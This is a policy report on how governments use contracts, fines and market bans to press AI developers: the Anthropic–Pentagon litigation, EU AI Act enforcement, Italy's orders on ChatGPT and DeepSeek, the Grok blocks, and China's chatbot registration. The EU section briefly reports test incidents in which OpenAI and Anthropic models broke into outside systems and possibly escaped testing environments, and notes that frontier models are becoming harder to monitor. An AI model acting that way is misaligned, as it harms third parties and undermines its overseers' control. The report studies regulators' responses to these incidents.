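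Lin had found similar evidence much less alarming. The refusals she considered occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about it. Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. These incidents show that a supplier's restrictions can cause trouble, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its model.

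The broader wording of the 2018 act may explain part of the disagreement. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

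On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't enforce the wider ban.

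### When an official threat violates free speech

The First Amendment limits what officials may threaten, even when they issue no formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but the Supreme Court held that its notices amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

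The Court applied the same principle to business pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views and offered to overlook one insurer's other violations in return. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not threaten companies with punishment to make them suppress its speech.

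Hegseth ordered defence contractors to cut ties with Anthropic, which resembles Vullo's alleged conduct. But Lin decided the dispute mainly as a case of direct retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

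The department argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin replied by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on business relationships as separate from speech. The department also said it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet.

Michael's own memo undermined this argument by listing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become an unacceptable risk. The day after the formal designation, he also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

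The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about the motive, finding that the department had acted over a term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for more AI regulation. The courts judged partly different actions, because only Lin had to rule on the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin's account fits the evidence better, because the complaint about the press appears in the department's official justification. But this may not protect the next company very well, because a more careful official would leave the complaint out, and a court would then have much less evidence of retaliation.

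### Should a supplier limit military uses?

The department mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. case, is more moderate in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

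According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. Commanders could hardly depend on such a call during an attack. Voters who disagree with Anthropic's managers about defence also cannot remove them.

Amodei replied that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company was declining to supply its product for two uses, one of which the product couldn't handle safely. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. His reply is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic was seeking a veto, since a customer who can leave isn't under the supplier's control. It would be less convincing if Claude were the only model good enough for an urgent task.

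The department's argument is a good reason for it to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify stopping the Food and Drug Administration's contractors from using Claude. Lin's ruling made roughly this distinction and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### When buying gives a government leverage

A customer's leverage depends first on how much of the company's revenue it can put at risk. Suppose the invented developer sells the defence ministry $500 million of services a year and earns another $5 billion a year from companies that supply the ministry. The ministry demands a contract term that would cost the developer $1 billion a year, because some staff and customers would leave in protest. If all lost revenue again counts as a loss, the developer refuses when it expects to lose only the ministry's business. It accepts if it also sees more than a 10% chance of losing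 the other $5 billion, because the expected loss from refusing is then more than $1 billion a year.

So the threat of a wider ban can work even if the company thinks a court will probably strike it down. But it didn't work on Anthropic, which kept both limits. Part of the reason may be that giving in would have been unusually damaging, since the company said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. Lin also suspended the wider ban within four weeks, before most of the predicted losses could occur.

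To have leverage, a customer also needs another supplier. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which made its threat to drop Anthropic credible. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or try to compel one of the companies. Rivals can therefore weaken a developer's ability to insist on safety conditions just by being willing to sell without them. A group of OpenAI and Google employees nonetheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

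Finally, a government loses leverage if it badly needs the product, because the supplier is less likely to believe a threat to cut ties for good. Trump and Hegseth both allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, because the military was already using it. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing further collaboration with the company.

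The dispute may have had more influence on other companies. Tillipman argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that by the time Trump signed his voluntary testing order in June, every other frontier developer had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. OpenAI quickly agreed to take part, and Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Fear of losing government business is only one possible reason OpenAI agreed.

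Tillipman describes how the government could turn voluntary testing into a condition of sale without a new law. An agency might first give bidders extra credit if their models have gone through government testing. Once most bidders have had their models tested, the agency can make testing a minimum requirement. FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud computing, followed a similar path. It began as guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was later written into law.

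Such conditions can also reach developers that sell nothing directly to the government. In 2026 the Department of Energy introduced a contract clause on "unbiased" AI that binds subcontractors at every level. A contractor that builds a service on another company's model must get matching promises from the developer or risk breaking its own contract. In a June memorandum, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which those firms are only subcontractors. Because these measures, unlike Hegseth's post, work through ordinary contract terms, a developer would find it harder to persuade a court that they were punishment for its speech.

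## The European Union's fines and market restrictions for AI models

The European Union has a law written for AI models, the AI Act, whereas American officials had to stretch an export law when they wanted Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to question a developer, test its model, tell it to fix or withdraw the model, and fine it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies and fined none of them.

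### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI during the negotiations. A Council of the EU negotiating paper shows that the governments focused on general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament wrote requirements for the underlying models.

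| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 10 August 2026 | Procedural rules for evaluations and fines enter into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market in August 2025 |

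For a year, developers had duties but faced no penalties. The AI Office planned to use the time to help them comply, according to EUbusiness. Developers must publish a summary of the data they used for training, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many had published only sketchy information or none. Developers have until 2027 to comply for older models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, so some of them may not have been late.

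The Commission adopted its procedural rules on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the powers they govern took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the rules took effect, eight days after the powers did. The EU has also postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

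### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to European Commission guidance, officials can also designate other models because of their abilities, number of users or access to tools. Providers of models in this category must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking.

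These rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. None requires the company to get permission before launching it.

### The Commission's powers, in order

The powers form a series much like the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, and most steps need some justification.

| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | A need for them in order to judge whether the company complies |
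| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require a reduction of risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Require other corrections, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | A finding that it broke the Act, or failed to comply at an earlier step, intentionally or through negligence |

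*Article 91*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires the Commission's requests for information to state their legal basis and purpose, specify what the company must send, and set a deadline. They must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for their answers. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. If it doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it, according to Euractiv.

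The AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states before it evaluates a model under *Article 92*. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets the Commission request access to the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. British and American testers, by contrast, get only the access a developer agrees to give them.

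The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent.

Before the Commission requires a change under Article 93, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company's model poses a systemic risk, the company can offer to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. No voluntary American pledge has become legally binding.

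Companies also have some procedural rights at this stage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes a passage of the Act that gives them the protections of a 2019 regulation on product safety. Authorities must normally give a company at least ten working days to reply before they restrict its product, except in an emergency. A company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision usually stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

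A fine requires a longer procedure. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The company can read the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see confidential parts of the file. The company can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to act, and this period restarts whenever it takes a formal step such as requesting information.

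*Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours those that are growing quickly. If a developer's turnover has tripled since then, the largest possible fine is 1% of its current turnover.

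### An emergency ban

The Commission's procedural rules also let it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find, on initial evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

The Commission's emergency power could work nearly as fast as the American order of June 2026, but the Commission would have to identify a breach, which Lutnick didn't do. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary bans, but it also prevents the Commission from using the power against a dangerous model whose developer has followed all the rules.

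In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for significant changes to the draft procedural rules. Companies might also challenge the emergency power in court, though no court has ruled on it yet. Implementing rules can fill in the details of an EU law but can't add new powers to it, and the Act's own articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that its rules only set out a procedure for doing so quickly.

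Enforcing a restriction also depends partly on fines. If a company ignores a request to withdraw a model, the penalty in Article 101 is again a fine of up to 3% of turnover. For the invented developer, six months without its large market would cost $5 billion, while the largest fine for staying would be $1.5 billion. Even so, the developer would probably comply, because the Commission could pursue it again if it continued, and few banks or hospitals would want to use a model that the authorities had told its maker to withdraw.

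### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what developers must achieve but leaves much of the method open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes methods for meeting these requirements. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose a systemic risk.

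By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

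The Code's safety chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, as many had already done voluntarily, and specifies much of its content. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that under Commitment 8 the framework must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division of responsibility resembles the White House accord's layers of control, except that the regulator can demand the framework and ask whether the company follows it.

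A company that signs the Code gets a ready-made way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that hasn't signed must find its own. In the first year, signatories also got particular help from the AI Office. If the Commission later decides to fine a signatory, Article 101 requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account, but doesn't specify by how much. The Commission can still use any of its powers against a signatory, and nothing in the Code stops victims from suing.

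Like the American pledges, the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign or later leaves still has to meet the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, then in 2026 signed the White House accord, which had no legal duties behind it.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, likewise told Euractiv that the Commission had first used its powers that week. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

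The Commission asked most of these companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published the form on training data or hadn't answered earlier, informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It wanted to know how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how they monitored use after release, how much access outside evaluators had, and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations.

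Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said the Commission hadn't sent the safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. This suggests that cooperation can spare a company formal questions, at least for a while.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. They had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) lists some of the questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies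 had changed in response. Officials also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Formal proceedings could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act may already have helped the Commission learn about incidents early. Officials said in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public found out. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The companies announced the incidents themselves soon afterwards, so they might have told European officials even without the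 Act.

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a testing environment.

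Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. OpenAI made Sol, one of the models involved, generally available on 9 July. If the test took place after the launch, OpenAI would find it hard to rely on the exemption for that model.

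The timing may be a bigger obstacle for the Commission. Both companies had disclosed their incidents by the end of July, but the Commission could impose fines only from 2 August. Although the duties already applied before then, the companies could argue that fines for their earlier conduct would be retroactive punishment. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on problems that continued into August, such as a poor risk assessment that the company hadn't corrected. It could also fine a company for misleading answers to the October questions.

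A law that took five years to prepare could therefore come a few days too late for its first big case. The preparation still helps because the Commission can now demand evidence about the incidents and use it to judge the companies' current safeguards.

### A small team of evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure covers more work than evaluation, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36, but the office is probably well short of it.

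Understaffing weakens some powers more than others. A few lawyers can write to 30 companies, but they can't tell whether a developer's account of its own tests is accurate. Checking that requires people who can run frontier models and recognise when a result looks wrong. In November, Pour Demain and other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, published an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to impose fines and remove models from the market.

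The Commission has some ways to address this. It can appoint outside experts, and Mätzler reports that it has named a lead scientific adviser for testing. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on a model. A whistleblower could be especially valuable, because an employee may know about an internal result that no outside tester would find. The AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek experts' advice, through a workshop, on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. This is sensible, but it suggests the office is still working out its methods.

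The Commission also doesn't intend to use its formal powers often. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may turn to the powers where discussions aren't enough. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting this way. But if a company thinks officials lack the staff to test its model, it has less reason to be frank in those discussions.

### American trade pressure

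Nearly all the companies that matter most to the AI Office are American, and the US government dislikes European rules on them. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The chip limits are a particularly serious threat to Europe, whose AI plans depend on American-designed chips.

The Commission sometimes enforces its rules anyway. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. American trade officials responded by naming European companies they might restrict, including Mistral. EU enforcement can also be slow, as the Commission had opened the case two years before the fine.

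A large AI fine would test the Commission's resolve much more than X's fine did. The largest possible fine for the hypothetical developer would be more than ten times what X had to pay. Officials would have to weigh the benefit of deterring other developers against the risk of tariffs on cars and other exports unrelated to AI.

Virkkunen has responded publicly that the Commission is ready "to take all necessary steps". EU leaders also renewed their push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with Congress, though she expected this to take time. A pact would make European enforcement look less like an attack on American companies. The open letter may have made it look more like one by arguing that stronger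 enforcement would benefit European businesses.

### Models that come to Europe late, or never

A company can also avoid European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. After questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, Google launched its Bard chatbot in Europe in July 2023, months later than in the United States. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep a model that could handle images out of Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. Apple announced AI features that June but didn't bring them to iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing competition law.

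These delays are weak evidence about the AI Act, because none of them came from its rules on general-purpose models. The Act has no approval stage, so a developer can launch in Europe on the same day as everywhere else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their main models there. But a threat to withhold a single product is fairly credible. A company that holds back its newest model can keep selling the older ones, so it loses much less than it would under a full market ban.

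The Commission had more difficulty with Anthropic's Mythos, which European officials wanted to examine in spring 2026, when only selected organisations had access. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cyber security model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* presented the offer as proof that European regulators depended on companies' goodwill.

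The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised that this would change. Once the powers began in August, he said, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). He may have been too confident. The Act covers companies that put a model on the EU market, and Anthropic could argue that it hadn't done so with a model offered only to selected American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was in September. And if the Commerce Department again barred foreigners from using a model, Anthropic might be unable to obey both American and EU law.

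Barring such a model from Europe wouldn't protect Europeans from it. An AI agent in an American laboratory can break into a server in Paris, and the open letter says AI systems have already attacked European computers.

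## National bans and China's registration before release

Individual countries, even those with small markets, have also used market access as leverage over AI companies. Italy kept ChatGPT out for about a month in 2023. In early 2026, Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for 12 days, and Indonesia blocked it for 22. China does not allow a chatbot to be released to the public until officials have registered it.

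### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last digits of payment cards. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or prohibit the processing of personal data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists its four objections. OpenAI hadn't told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on them. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. Nothing kept out children under 13, although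 OpenAI's terms excluded them.

Italy's order used an existing power that staff had exercised for years, though nobody had written it with chatbots in mind. The order didn't mention closing ChatGPT, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access throughout Italy. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

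OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video link on 5 April. Six days later the authority offered to suspend its order on nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out. Seven of them were due by 30 April. OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April that it had met those seven, and it restored access the same day (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023)). The company had:

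- published an explanation of how it used personal data to train its models
- given Europeans a form for objecting to this use or asking for deletion
- let users keep their conversations out of training
- named "legitimate interest", one of the grounds the GDPR allows, as its legal basis for training
- asked new users for their date of birth and existing users to confirm their age

These changes took few resources, and none of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model. OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct false statements about people, and the Garante had agreed to accept deletion where correction was technically impossible.

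According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI let users all over Europe opt out of training, so an order from Italy, which had 1.8 million monthly users, changed the service across the continent. OpenAI might have done some of this anyway, because other European authorities were also asking questions and set up a joint task force that spring. But it had run ChatGPT for four months without these measures and introduced them within 17 days of receiving the Garante's list, so the order was probably the main reason for the changes.

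OpenAI had much less reason to hurry once ChatGPT was back, and it did worse on a condition that fell due after that. It was supposed to agree on an information campaign with the Garante and run it on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, but it only placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them, without consulting the Garante first. The Garante objected but didn't reimpose the ban, although it had kept the right to act again.

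### A fine that didn't last

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) puts this at 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, against a legal maximum of 4% for the most serious violations. More than a third of the fine, €5.68 million, was for the failed information campaign.

OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and promised to appeal, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI also said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. If so, that revenue was only about €750,000, and a month's ban cost the company very little directly. OpenAI probably complied so quickly because it feared that other European regulators would copy Italy.

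In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main European office. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, holding that an unfinished case must move to the new lead authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

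The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that other European authorities had already passed their files to Ireland, which is now responsible for that question. It also cites the privacy group noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on big technology companies. Noyb often criticizes the Irish regulator, but a company that believed the figure would have little reason to fear an Irish fine.

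The ban produced changes within a month, while the fine took far longer and produced nothing. Italy could not simply repeat the ban today, because Ireland's regulator now leads oversight and the GDPR allows the Garante to act alone only in urgent cases, for no more than three months.

### DeepSeek and two Italian regulators

The Garante's next big target, the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025, as the chatbot was attracting millions of downloads, the Garante asked the companies how they used personal data. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, that the GDPR didn't apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

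On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), the Garante objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China, had a privacy policy only in English and had appointed no representative in the EU. The order also records that the website still worked and that people who had already registered could still log in.

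OpenAI wanted to sell to European businesses and was about to open an office in Dublin. DeepSeek had no European office and offered its chatbot for free, so Italy had little it could take away from the company. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists the order among the authority's most important interventions of the year but mentions no change that DeepSeek made in response.

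Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, made smaller demands of DeepSeek and secured more changes. It had investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In December 2025 it closed the case without finding a violation, in return for commitments described in GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. DeepSeek had 90 days to put a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box, add another for medical, legal and financial questions, and translate its terms. It also promised to work on reducing hallucinations, which it already had strong commercial reasons to do. By April 2026 the warnings were in place, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

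So a company that had denied being in the Italian market agreed to translate its terms for Italian customers. Adding a few banners was too small a concession to be worth disputing.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

At the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X were getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and posting the results. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, calling the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia blocked it the next day. The Malaysian regulator had already sent X two letters and, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026), rejected both replies because they relied on users to report bad images and ignored the risks in the tool's design.

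Other governments were acting at the same time, which makes it hard to say what the two blocks achieved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
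| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access |

The first change came before the blocks, so they can't have caused it. The change satisfied almost nobody. Clara Chappaz, France's AI ambassador, called it a "scam" (Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026)), because anyone who paid could still make the images.

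The change of 14 January was more serious and applied to users worldwide. By then X faced blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, but Ofcom could also fine it up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A tenth of worldwide revenue is probably more than X and xAI earn in Indonesia and Malaysia together. The blocks were already in force, whereas any British fine was at least months away. The blocks may have added to the pressure, but X would quite likely have made this change without them.

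The blocks' own effect is clearer from the terms on which countries restored access. Malaysia lifted its block after X promised "additional preventive and security measures", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Before restoring access, Indonesia obtained a written commitment with specific steps, and it reserved the right to suspend Grok again. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (APSN, 2026). In January xAI told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude pornography completely.

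These promises went further on paper than anything X had offered before the blocks, and officials could check them by trying the tool. But X gave up little by making them, because it had already announced the main restriction for everyone, and a stricter filter for one country affects few customers. The restrictions also didn't always work. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards reported in early February that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even when the journalists had told it that those people didn't consent.

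Legal pressure elsewhere has lasted much longer than the blocks. In November 2026 two Democratic attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that the companies had harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards in designing and launching the chatbot (The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)).

### How China registers a chatbot

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must pass a security assessment and register before it opens. In practice, that category includes nearly every public chatbot.

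A company first tests its own service. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and accounts officials can use to try the model. The provincial office runs its own checks and forwards the file to Beijing, which makes the final decision. The process commonly takes several months. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model can use a shorter procedure.

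The CAC had registered more than 700 services by the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. It publishes only the names of services that pass, so the total doesn't show how often it rejects a company.

A technical standard from February 2024 set the requirements for passing, and a national standard with similar requirements has since replaced it. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, including undermining the state, discrimination, theft of business secrets and invasion of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 questions about these risks and tests the model on a random 1,000, of which it must answer at least 900 acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which contains questions it should answer, including some about politics and history. This limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses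 to discuss anything sensitive. Staff must also check 4,000 random items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable.

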